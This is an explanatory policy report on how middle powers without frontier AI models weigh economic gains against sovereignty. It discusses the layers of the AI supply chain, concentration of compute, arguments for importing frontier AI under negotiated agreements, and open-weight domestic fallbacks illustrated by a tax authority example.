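# Economic ambition and sovereignty in national AI strategies: the choices of middle powers without frontier models

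## What middle powers depend on when they use AI

National AI strategies are government plans for developing, buying and using artificial intelligence (AI). In most cases, the country wants the growth and better public services that AI may bring, but foreign companies own the most capable systems. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Almost all of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China.

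Countries in this position are often called middle powers. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still want to influence how it develops and who governs it. The term usually also implies some economic or diplomatic weight, as with Japan, India or France, though smaller states face many of the same choices. The European Union is harder to classify. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks it beside the US and China as a leader across most of the technology, but also reports that Europe imports over 80 per cent of its technology stack. That dependence on imports is a reason to count EU members as middle powers.

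"Sovereignty" is harder to define. Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which is broad enough to cover nearly any policy. Tanner and colleagues use the term for a spectrum of strategies that give a country more capacity to make its own decisions about critical AI, and they expressly exclude autarky. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), needed a definition that would let it count projects, so it requires each one to have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment. Under all of these definitions, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and a country can have considerable sovereignty over its data but none over its chips.

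### One request, layer by layer

Using AI requires a set of inputs called the AI stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from a common five-layer version (energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications) and adds data, talent and several other things that policy discussions tend to leave out. To see the layers, suppose a doctor at a public hospital in Lisbon asks an American model to summarise a patient's record.

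The doctor clicks a button in the hospital's records software, which is the application layer. A local firm may well have written this software. It is subject to Portuguese and European law, and the hospital can switch it off or replace it. The people who can switch off the layers beneath it are mostly elsewhere.

The patient's record now leaves the hospital and goes to an American company. The hospital and its suppliers must still obey European privacy law, but the company also answers to American courts. Tanner and colleagues say one security worry behind sovereignty policies is that a foreign government may obtain data through its own legal orders or compel a provider to cooperate.

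The request reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software use another company's model. The hospital never holds a copy of the model. The developer runs it, a step called inference, and sends back text. The developer also owns the model and can close the account or change its terms. The US government can stop the service too, through an export control, a legal rule that requires government permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or persons. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article on technology blocs, calls the few dominant AI firms "digital warlords" because they decide who gets access and on what conditions. The term is a bit strong for companies that an American export rule can bind, but a private company can refuse a customer without any government asking it to.

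The developer probably does not own the computers its model runs on, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference, according to the research group Epoch AI. Users therefore also depend on a second company, usually a cloud provider, which has its own contract and can pull out independently. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The data centre might be in Virginia or in Portugal. A data centre in Portugal uses Portuguese electricity and is subject to Portuguese planning law and, in the last resort, the Portuguese police, but its owner is still an American company.

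Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced kind. American, Taiwanese and Dutch authorities could each block future deliveries, but they would find it much harder to interfere with chips already installed, which usually keep working.

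Electricity is the most local layer because it comes from the grid that supplies the data centre, which may not be the grid that supplies the hospital. Somebody also has to employ the engineers who keep all of these layers running.

The layers fail at very different speeds. If the developer or the American government stops the service, the hospital loses its summaries the same day. If new chips stop arriving, the country's machines keep working but fall behind over some years. A country can't stockpile answers from a model on somebody else's computers the way it can stockpile gas or spare parts.

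*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium and chip packaging, and compares them with 117 policy documents. About a third of the references in those documents concern only four elements, including public subsidy and data governance. The documents never mention a third of the elements. Governments write about the visible end of the chain, such as language models and investment totals, and tend to miss the materials and packaging that come before.

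### How concentrated the stack is

Compute means processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate of where it is located, draws on customs records and domestic production figures. It reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries combined, and some of that is surely in data centres that American companies own.

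The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put it at 78 per cent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of those chips are weaker models. China's share is also less certain than the American one, because customs records capture smuggling poorly. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI's median figure for smuggled chips was roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025.

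CNAS opens its index with a higher figure, stating that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the US and China. This rests on data from May 2025, when Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters in the US and 15 per cent in China. The newer figures add up to 82 per cent, but they measure chips acquired since 2022 rather than clusters in operation, so the lower total is not evidence that the rest of the world is catching up. Stanford HAI estimates that total capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that bought no chips for a year would see its share fall by about 70 per cent.

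Models and money are at least as lopsided. CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. According to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web (2026), American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double China's total from the year before. Private AI investment that year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The investment gap somewhat overstates the American lead because it excludes state money, on which the Chinese effort relies heavily. It is more useful for a middle power to compare these sums with its own budget. CNAS finds that outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed public commitments to sovereign AI rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars.

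The alternative supply of AI chips is also small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Owning it, hosting it, and keeping it running

Arguments about sovereignty often go wrong because people use the word for four different things: who owns a system, whose laws apply to it, where it is physically located, and whether it would keep working if the supplier withdrew.

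Companies in the AI supply chain often operate outside the country where they are based. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of link gives a government control by itself. The Swiss state can regulate a head office, but the company's factories may be abroad. Vietnam can inspect foreign-owned factories on its territory, but the owners decide what those factories make.

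A country can own AI infrastructure without running it. Under a 2024 deal that Tanner and colleagues describe, G42, the United Arab Emirates' state-aligned AI conglomerate, owns the physical infrastructure in the Emirates. Microsoft, an American company, has operational control, makes many of the security decisions, and is responsible for complying with an agreement between governments. Similarly, Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that requiring data to be stored locally does not stop a foreign company from accessing or managing it.

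The hospital would care most about the remaining test, continuity, which is whether its AI would keep working if the supplier withdrew. A data centre can be on national soil, nationally owned and subject to national law and still fail this test if it only passes requests to a model hosted abroad. A hospital could do badly on ownership and still pass if it ran someone else's open-weight model, one whose learned parameters the developer has published for anyone to download, on American-designed chips in its own basement. Most governments seem to take a similar view of models. CNAS finds that they care less about having built a model than about being able to run, modify and govern it at home. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates and outside services can gradually bring back foreign dependence unless somebody in the country has the skill to maintain the system.

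### Weaponised interdependence

Dependence on foreigners is normal in trade and mostly harmless. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of when it becomes dangerous. It starts from the finding in network research that large networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few nodes become hubs with far more connections than the rest. If money, goods or information have to pass through a hub, a state with authority over that hub can use it against others.

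Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use its control of a network hub. It can deny others access to the network, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. According to their abstract, the state needs effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it order these actions.

The second condition helps explain what the US could do in each of their two case studies. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, the US and its allies could both watch others and cut them off, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the US could watch without anyone's consent but had no institutions for cutting another state off. The target need not be an enemy. When the US reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties fell on foreign firms, some with no presence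 in America, and European allies protested to little effect.

AI looks more like the financial case. The main developers and cloud companies are under American jurisdiction, and export controls provide a legal means of cutting off access. The withdrawal of two leading American models in June 2026 made that possibility much less theoretical. Surveillance is also at least technically possible, because a provider ordinarily handles the text its customers send, which in the Lisbon case is a medical record.

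Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman are arguing against, took an older and more relaxed view. They held that such networks have several possible hubs, that dependence tends to run both ways, and that the imbalances shrink with time. The compute figures do not show any shrinking so far, but the point about several hubs has held up better, given how much of the chip supply runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands. Farrell has moved some way towards it. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, summarises an article with Newman arguing that America is no longer the only power with chokepoints. China's hold on rare earths is the obvious example.

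### Two goals, three positions

Most of the reasons governments give for their AI policies fall under two goals. One is economic growth and better public services. The other is security and self-government, which includes keeping vital systems running, protecting sensitive data and having AI that reflects the country's own language and law.

One project sometimes serves both economic ambition and sovereignty, as when a model trained on a national language makes a public service usable for more people, but the two often conflict. The quickest way to improve hospital paperwork is to buy the best model available, and that model is foreign. CSET observes that countries behind the frontier can end up putting rapid adoption ahead of sovereignty. Tanner and colleagues add that domestic systems may cost more, perform worse and end up as stranded investment. (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC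 are donors to Brookings, which published their report and states that donations did not influence the findings.) The risk of relying on a foreign model grows with the benefit. A hospital can drop AI summaries without much disruption after a one-month trial, but not after using them for five years and staffing its wards accordingly.

Singh and Sengupta write this trade-off down as a planning problem. They score a country's sovereignty, S, as a weighted sum of its capacity in data, compute, models and "norms" (how far AI reflects local languages and values). Openness to foreign technology, O, runs from 0 for autarky to 1 for full participation. The government then chooses its spending and its openness to maximise

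W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k set the size of the gains from openness, p is the cost of exposure and λ is how much the country minds the risk. The gains flatten out as openness rises while the exposure cost climbs in a straight line, so unless the answer falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best level is O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k. A country that worries more about exposure should open up less, which is sensible if unsurprising. The hard part is putting numbers on λ and p. A steady cost per unit of openness is also an odd way to describe a cut-off, which costs nothing for years and then a great deal in one day.

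No middle power can be completely self-sufficient in AI. Chatham House considers this impossible even for the superpowers, and CNAS notes that the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. There are three main positions on how much dependence to accept. The import position is to buy frontier AI from abroad and negotiate terms that make losing access less likely. The fallback position is also to buy it, but to keep less capable systems under domestic control at chosen layers, ready to take over if foreign access is lost. The independence position is to build AI, alone or with other countries, without American or Chinese suppliers. Supporters of the three positions want broadly similar things, and disagree mainly about how much worse the substitutes are and how likely a cut-off is.

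## The case for importing frontier AI on negotiated terms

The fullest statement of the import position is *Import Imperatives* (Leicht, 2026). Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published it in the newsletter Threading the Needle in February 2026. It describes two mistakes a middle power can make. A government can assume that good AI will be available on the market like any other software, then scramble later for access on whatever terms are left. Or it can take frontier AI seriously, conclude that it must build its own, and spend years and a lot of money finding out that it can't. Leicht wants governments to buy the best models from abroad under agreements they negotiate, and to keep some weaker capability closer to home.

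### Why buy the best?

Leicht argues that countries need the best AI models because they will use AI in competition with rivals who have them, and small differences may decide who wins. This is a reply to the natural objection that buyers rarely need the best of anything. Talented staff outperform mediocre ones, for example, but no country makes it a strategic priority to pay everyone a star's salary.

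For companies, the danger is a foreign competitor with a stronger model. Leicht expects AI to make competition faster and more international, so a gap between models could handicap a whole national industry. The example is high-frequency trading, where firms build expensive infrastructure to save microseconds, but few markets are that extreme. A hospital in Lisbon won't lose patients to one in Boston because its model writes slightly worse summaries, and many ordinary businesses are more like the hospital than the trading firms.

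A less familiar argument concerns government's own use of AI. Officials will have to deal with what everyone else produces with AI, including regulatory filings, legal challenges and automated messages. A ministry can't choose how much it receives, since that depends on the tools companies and citizens use. If its own tools are weaker, it may fall behind the people it is supposed to regulate.

Access to frontier AI also matters for defence. Attackers can get near-frontier AI by bypassing a model's safeguards, stealing a model or downloading an open-weight one, and can then use it for cyberattacks or work on chemical and biological weapons. Leicht admits that nobody is sure whether AI favours attack or defence overall, but better models seem to help both, so a country with a worse model than its adversaries is at a disadvantage.

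Leicht argues that the odds of needing a frontier model somewhere important are "decent" and that a responsible government shouldn't bet against them, though he doesn't claim that every task needs one. The strength of this argument for insurance depends on the frontier premium, the gap in value between the best models and the cheaper alternatives.

### Why not build?

Training frontier models takes capital, energy, chips and talent, plus enough sales to pay for the next model. Leicht thinks every country except the US and China is already outmatched on these, and that the gap will widen because the current leading models were trained in data centres much smaller than today's. The most ambitious middle-power projects are meant to match the capacity America had a year earlier, but America will have more by then.

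Some governments hope for a new method that needs far less compute. Leicht answers that the search for new methods also takes compute, that any useful method would probably need large infrastructure before it mattered strategically, and that the leading developers have adopted new methods several times without losing their lead. These arguments apply best to countries acting alone. In the introduction to a later interview, Reed says Leicht now thinks middle powers should build their own frontier models together.

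Countries that can't win the race to build frontier AI can still do well by using it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a Carnegie paper, says middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting it to their governments and economies.

### The trouble with national champions

A middle power can produce AI that is, in Leicht's phrase, "just fine". Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada do roughly this. They are fast followers that copy what has worked at the frontier more cheaply, partly through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

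It is unclear how long followers can afford this strategy. Suppose a follower spends a tenth of what a leader spends, and the leader's costs rise from $10 billion to $50 billion. The follower's costs then rise from $1 billion to $5 billion. If, as Leicht fears, most of the revenue goes to developers at the very frontier, the follower has to find the extra $4 billion without extra customers to help pay for it.

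Governments are also slow to abandon projects like this when they fail. A shock can prompt a government that has ignored AI to change course, but one that has spent a couple of hundred million on a national model can respond to any shock by saying that the model is progressing well. Cancelling it would mean admitting the money was wasted and would look disloyal to local innovators, so ministers wait another year. Leicht calls this "perhaps the most dangerous position to be in".

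The losses to everyone else may be larger than the project's budget. A weaker product needs customers, and the state can supply them by burdening foreign rivals with regulation, giving tax privileges to users of domestic products, or steering its own purchasing. Each of these measures gets people to use a worse tool. Leicht's example is French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting logging into an official substitute for Zoom, then give up and use the phone. A rule that keeps one AI company in business could slow down work in every hospital and ministry in the country.

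*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026), a fictional scenario from June 2026, imagines Germany and France proposing in 2027 to require European-only AI for critical public-sector work. Criminals then get hold of a powerful open model, and the organisations that switched to European providers early pay ransoms because their defences are behind the frontier. The story shows why a preference for domestic models is hardest to justify in cyber defence, though it isn't evidence that these events will happen.

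Leicht would still allow national champions. A government could give them limited support that doesn't discriminate against imports, for as long as following the frontier remains affordable, but it should never believe that they are on their way to reaching it.

### What the agreements would say

Middle powers already import a lot of AI, mostly by downloading open models, paying for API access or buying ordinary subscriptions. Leicht considers none of these reliable enough. Open models are available only as long as someone keeps publishing them. American companies find it hard to make money from models they give away, and China might stop once other countries rely on its models. API and subscription terms come from young companies that are still experimenting with prices and products, and customers usually can't enforce much against these companies.

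The proposed remedy is a framework agreement between a government and a major developer. It would cover what the government receives and set guarantees and conditions for the contracts that private companies in the country then sign. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries are a precedent, though Leicht finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy. The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the US came closer, but had stalled by the time the essay appeared.

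Leicht separates three things that could go wrong under such an agreement, because a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

The mildest is price gouging, where the supplier raises its rates or stops offering the full-strength version, as software vendors tend to do. Importers can protect themselves by staying able to switch suppliers. Data-centre deals should not tie a building to one company's models, and the software around a model (the "scaffolding") should also work with a competitor's model. In the Lisbon case, the hospital's records software could then send the same request to another developer. Leicht notes that developers might like to export their own custom chips, which lock the customer in, while importers will want general-purpose ones.

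Restricted supply is harder to deal with. Running a model for foreign customers uses computing power that the exporter could use for a large training run or for customers at home. Providers might also hold back capacity to keep prices up, which is why Leicht compares them to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. An exporter can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. In *Europe 2031*, the US rations frontier AI by country in 2029, and most of Europe has its allocation from American cloud companies halved.

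Leicht suggests buying compute from many places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centres, so that no single constraint affects the whole supply. Domestic compute would protect a country better, but at considerable cost. Spreading purchases across locations helps less than it seems to, because some of those data centres will belong to the same few American companies.

No contract removes the risk of a total cut-off, for which Leicht's comparison is Russia. Self-sufficiency doesn't remove it at an affordable price either, because a country that runs its whole economy on its own models and compute is "going to be broke by the time wartime comes around". Leicht proposes high-security domestic data centres for national-security work, contracts with developers that allow for it, and a fast follower somewhere among close allies. European countries could share Mistral as a joint reserve,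 which might also keep it in business. So even the leading argument for importing includes a small fallback for a few vital uses.

### Sovereignty as choice, and the seller's side

The Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation of the former British prime minister, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what sovereignty means. Its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI is a revolution leaders cannot opt out of, and defines sovereignty as "a question of agency and choice". On this definition, a state is sovereign if it can decide deliberately how to use and govern AI, even if foreigners own much of it. The press release, *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), gives the framework as "Control, Steer, Depend" and quotes Blair's promise that countries which deploy AI widely and negotiate their place well "will not see their sovereignty eroded". In *Sovereignty in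 the age of AI*, Barasa and Tay apply the idea to Asia-Pacific governments and contrast it with a Western habit of treating sovereignty as ownership.

This is useful advice for a finance ministry that can't afford to own everything. But Blair's promise is partly true by definition, because if a deliberate choice to depend on someone counts as sovereignty, dependence can't reduce it. The government's careful choice of supplier is still little help to a hospital whose AI stops working.

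Leicht also helped write the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which urges Washington to run an export programme for treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. The programme would organise American companies into consortia, use diplomats to find customers and answer their worries about sovereignty, and help finance projects in countries short of capital. Washington has since moved in this direction. The Atlantic Council describes an American AI Export Program that offers financing and would integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with the American stack.

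The report openly argues that America should embed its technology and standards abroad "before credible alternatives emerge", and it favours "durable integration" over quick sales. *Import Imperatives* advises buyers to make sure they can switch suppliers. Both sides can gain from a sale, but their interests conflict over exit terms, so a buyer should expect to bargain hard for the right to leave.

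### What to offer in return

Terms this good have a price. Holders of the import position mostly propose paying with places to build data centres and with industrial know-how.

American technology companies need many sites for data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest companies' spending for the year at about $670 billion. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said these companies would probably like to spread out, because concentrating their inference in one country is risky and data centres face a political backlash at home. They won't do so if a site takes four years to build. A country that could get a gigawatt built in one to two years (18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark) could ask for "access parity". Forethought, a research group, similarly calls for equal commercial terms with American companies.

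*Europe 2031* proposes this trade on a continental scale. It calls for tens of gigawatts on European soil, with special economic zones and faster permits, and for American partners who accept European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. It says that it is "not meant to be a prediction" and that it was written without money from the AI industry. It also says that Leicht's input "heavily shaped" the storyline, so it is not an independent opinion. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, objects that the story dramatises the danger of ignoring such a future but leaves out the danger of committing to it when it isn't coming. The omission matters here because a government can't easily take back the land and grid connections it has handed out.

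Middle powers can also offer their industrial strengths. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht suggested in December 2025 that Germans would sooner accept making industrial components in exchange for frontier access than building models from scratch. Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine" develops this into a partnership in which American developers supply models and European manufacturers supply data and expertise. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra quotes it at length in a hostile reply, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026). Under Leicht's proposal, governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Allies would share in the growth and "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return", and neither side could force the other out because each would need the other.

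*Europe 2031* is more cautious here. It proposes opening industrial data to domestic AI developers, screening foreign investment in manufacturers, and accepting American partnerships that bring lasting gains. The caution seems right insofar as a host country can't take back what a company has learned about how a factory sets up its machines, whereas it can still regulate a data centre on its land ten years later.

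Caffarra's main objection, in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), is that the side with better alternatives gets the profits in a bargain, and a factory deeply integrated with one model no longer has any alternatives. The supplier can then reopen the contract, whatever it promised. Europeans heard similar promises of fair access from app stores and search engines, and Caffarra thinks they fared badly. This is a strong objection to "Alliance Engine" and a weaker one to *Import Imperatives*, which recommends that buyers keep their models replaceable. It is hard to see how a factory could integrate deeply with a model and also keep it replaceable.

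### Can a contract bind Washington?

A contract with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers, whatever their contracts, until the government lifted the controls.

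Leicht had answered this objection in advance, arguing that governments would avoid a cut-off because it is a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and the exporting companies' business for a long time. But that prospect only deters officials who are thinking about foreign customers. In *The Moonshot*, written after the shutdown, Leicht says the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage".

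Two arguments in the reply still have some force. The first is that a country that turns down frontier models because it might lose access to them goes without them anyway. This holds for paperwork, where an interruption is a nuisance, but much less well for a service that people would die without. The second is that hosting data centres and supplying industry would give Washington something to lose. It might, but the directive in June ended up taking the models away from Americans too, and that prospect didn't prevent it. Hosting and industrial ties look more likely to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one, because allies would start complaining and American companies would start losing money once it began.

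## The case for keeping a fallback at chosen layers

If hosting data centres and supplying industry can at best shorten a cut-off from foreign AI, a government still has to decide what its hospitals and tax offices do until access returns. Supporters of a fallback therefore accept dependence on a foreign supplier only where something else could take its place, so that losing the supplier would mean worse service for a while rather than no service.

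*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Most phones can now use several of these systems, so a European driver can rely on GPS without worrying much that the United States will cut it off. The three alternatives together cost tens of billions of dollars, which shows how expensive a substitute is when it has to be a full copy.

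### Which layers need a substitute

In its September 2026 essay on middle powers, Brookings calls for "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps alternatives at the layers that matter most to it and manages its dependence at the rest. The suggested alternatives include jointly bought stocks of advanced chips, workloads that can move between clouds, smaller specialised models, and open-weight models in case a government restricts proprietary ones. Brookings concedes that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute. Japan's Noetra project, for example, is developing Japanese models for robots and factories but plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American law.

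Unlike oil, chips held in reserve fall further behind newer ones every year, so it makes more sense to use them for ordinary work until an emergency comes.

The Brookings report by Tanner and colleagues calls its version "managed interdependence". It is more useful to an official with a budget because it gives four questions to ask about each layer. Would a disruption at that layer hold back the rest of the stack? Could the government improve its position within three to five years? Do real alternatives exist, or does one firm or country dominate? Where foreign supply is unavoidable, can contracts, extra suppliers or technical design reduce the exposure?

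A disruption in advanced lithography would eventually hurt everyone, but no government can build a second ASML in five years, so money spent trying would mostly be wasted. A model outage, by contrast, hurts the same day, but open-weight alternatives already exist, and a government could have one running within months. For countries that can't afford frontier training, Tanner and colleagues therefore recommend open-weight models, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen data) and independent evaluation.

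### Chatham House's four routes

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four ways to gain more control, of which only hedging is strictly a fallback.

A country that specialises tries to dominate one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with ASML's lithography machines. It is hard to predict which niche will matter in the 2030s and then hold on to it. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind a major strategic loss for the UK. Specialising also doesn't provide a fallback in other parts of the supply chain. ASML gives the Dutch government bargaining power, but not a replacement if a model used by its tax inspectors stops working.

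A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower in return for guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates gave up on full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in America's Stargate data-centre project. Alignment is close to the import position, and Chatham House calls it a bet on the superpower staying willing and able to help, "not a hedge".

Countries can also bargain together and share the cost of a fallback, which makes it cheaper for each of them. France backs Mistral at home, while the EU pools supercomputers, research money and regulation. Even so, EU countries still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and frontier models.

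Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips, American clouds and American frontier models while also working with domestic firms such as SoftBank and investing in Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House advises countries that hedge to set money aside and negotiate with replacement suppliers in advance, so that they can switch quickly. This takes skilled staff, and buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers at once may make all three suspicious.

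### What the fallback costs

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey propose a four-part fallback for a state that starts with little AI capability. Their rough estimate of its cost is tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Part of the portfolio | What it involves | Rough cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Nationally controlled computers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier or government withdraws a model |
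| Control of data | Legal authority over the data that trains and passes through AI systems, and power to audit them | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country can't judge or absorb what it buys |

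Only domestic inference keeps a service going after a foreign model disappears. A national model can't run without it, and data law can't replace a model that answers taxpayers' questions. Evaluators are easy to overlook, but without them nobody knows whether the replacement model is any good. Woodward and Rogoyski give these costs as orders of magnitude and don't say when the hardware would need replacing, but the inference cost will probably recur every few years.

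The portfolio can't prevent a withdrawal either. Britain is buying domestic inference, national models, evaluation and talent, but British users still lost access to the American models in June 2026.

### A tax authority switches over

Suppose a tax authority in a mid-sized European country uses an American frontier model for most of its paperwork. The model answers taxpayers' routine questions, drafts letters, summarises case files and helps the IT department with old software. Then the model stops responding in the middle of the filing season.

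If a public authority lost its chatbot, long queues would quickly return. When the Finnish Tax Administration first offered live chat, its staff were constantly busy and the queue was so full that most customers couldn't get in. A chatbot now answers the easy questions.

A prepared authority would send its requests through its own gateway rather than directly to the American company. If the company's model became unavailable, an engineer could redirect requests to an open-weight model already loaded in a domestic data centre, and staff could keep working with a weaker assistant. Woodward and Rogoyski want the weights stored locally, with enough computing power to run them, because a hosted service or download site can be shut off as easily as the original model.

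The hardware the authority needs depends on how much of the old service it wants to keep. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is at the top end. Its parameters alone take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, which is software for running open models, the model barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 B200 chips. A nearly full server has little memory left for serving many users at once, and Moonshot AI, the model's developer, recommends 64 chips or more.

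Prices are harder to estimate. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for earlier large open models at over $200,000. If every eight chips cost at least that much, 64 would cost at least $1.6 million, and the newer chips are probably considerably more expensive. This is still small compared with the cost of a national portfolio.

A much smaller machine can handle routine questions. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a rival to the Portuguese government's commercial chatbot, which covers more than 2,300 public services. Theirs runs on a single machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. It finds up to three relevant official pages and passes them to a small open model, which writes the answer. The team reports that its system performs about as well as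 the commercial product on well-defined tasks like this, though it was judging its own work.

Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency already uses in its work the kind of AI system that others would keep for emergencies. The system uses only open-weight models and runs on hardware under institutional control. After a pilot, the agency is extending it and expects more than 7,000 employees to use it daily. INSAIT, the Sofia University institute that developed the system, considers it competitive with paid products on the agency's own tasks, though INSAIT is not a neutral judge. Its model is also based on Google's Gemma 3.

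Running a fallback also takes engineers to maintain the system and tax specialists to notice when the weaker model gets the law wrong. A tax authority that waited for an emergency before installing a model might spend the filing season debugging it. When Kimi K3's weights came out, for example, vLLM could offer only a prepackaged version of its software, which relied on several pre-release components. Government bodies can share some of the expense. In the Netherlands, eight ministries with about 26,500 civil servants have signed up to a government-run chatbot and will split the costs, according to NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website.

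Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular failover tests for security-critical work. The Lisbon team's test set is a decent template for a tax office. It has 146 questions, each in a plain and a wordier version, and some have no proper answer, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot consultation. The tax office should also occasionally move its real traffic to the fallback for an afternoon, because a test of answer quality wouldn't show that the machine can serve only 300 people rather than 3,000.

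Woodward and Rogoyski suggest contracting with at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and keeping the open-weight fallback. They also want contract clauses on notice and transition, where suppliers will agree to them. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president gave American security agencies similar advice about using diverse suppliers. Buying one model through two clouds doesn't count as having two suppliers, because in June customers of the major cloud platforms lost Anthropic's models at the same time as everyone else.

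In practice, "different governments" mostly means those of the US and China, and few European tax authorities would send tax returns to a company under Chinese law. Storing the weights locally avoids much of this problem, since a Chinese model on a properly isolated European server can't send anything to China. A tax authority's lawyers would still need to review the licence, because LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* warns that Kimi K3 has a custom licence instead of a standard open-source one.

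A fallback should still handle standard questions and letters well, but it would do some other tasks worse. The small system may not be able to take a whole case file, because the Lisbon team limits the instructions, documents and question to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) in total, and a contested assessment could easily run longer. Kimi K3 can take up to a million tokens, but on limited hardware all users would have to wait. Results on the largest software jobs would also be worse, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones on tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours.

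### Too weak in a crisis?

A country needs its fallback in an emergency, when a second-best model is least acceptable. Woodward and Rogoyski partly accept this objection, calling a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Sorting security logs, prioritising patches and reviewing code don't need a frontier model. But in British and American government tests, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. A country with a weaker model than its attackers is therefore still at a disadvantage.

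Woodward and Rogoyski reply that, with a fallback, a withdrawal of access would "degrade capability rather than remove it". This is convincing for the tax authority, because the June controls kept the more widely used of the two models from foreign customers for about 19 days, and clumsier letters for that long would be a small loss. It is much less convincing for a power grid under attack, which is one reason Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of frontier access.

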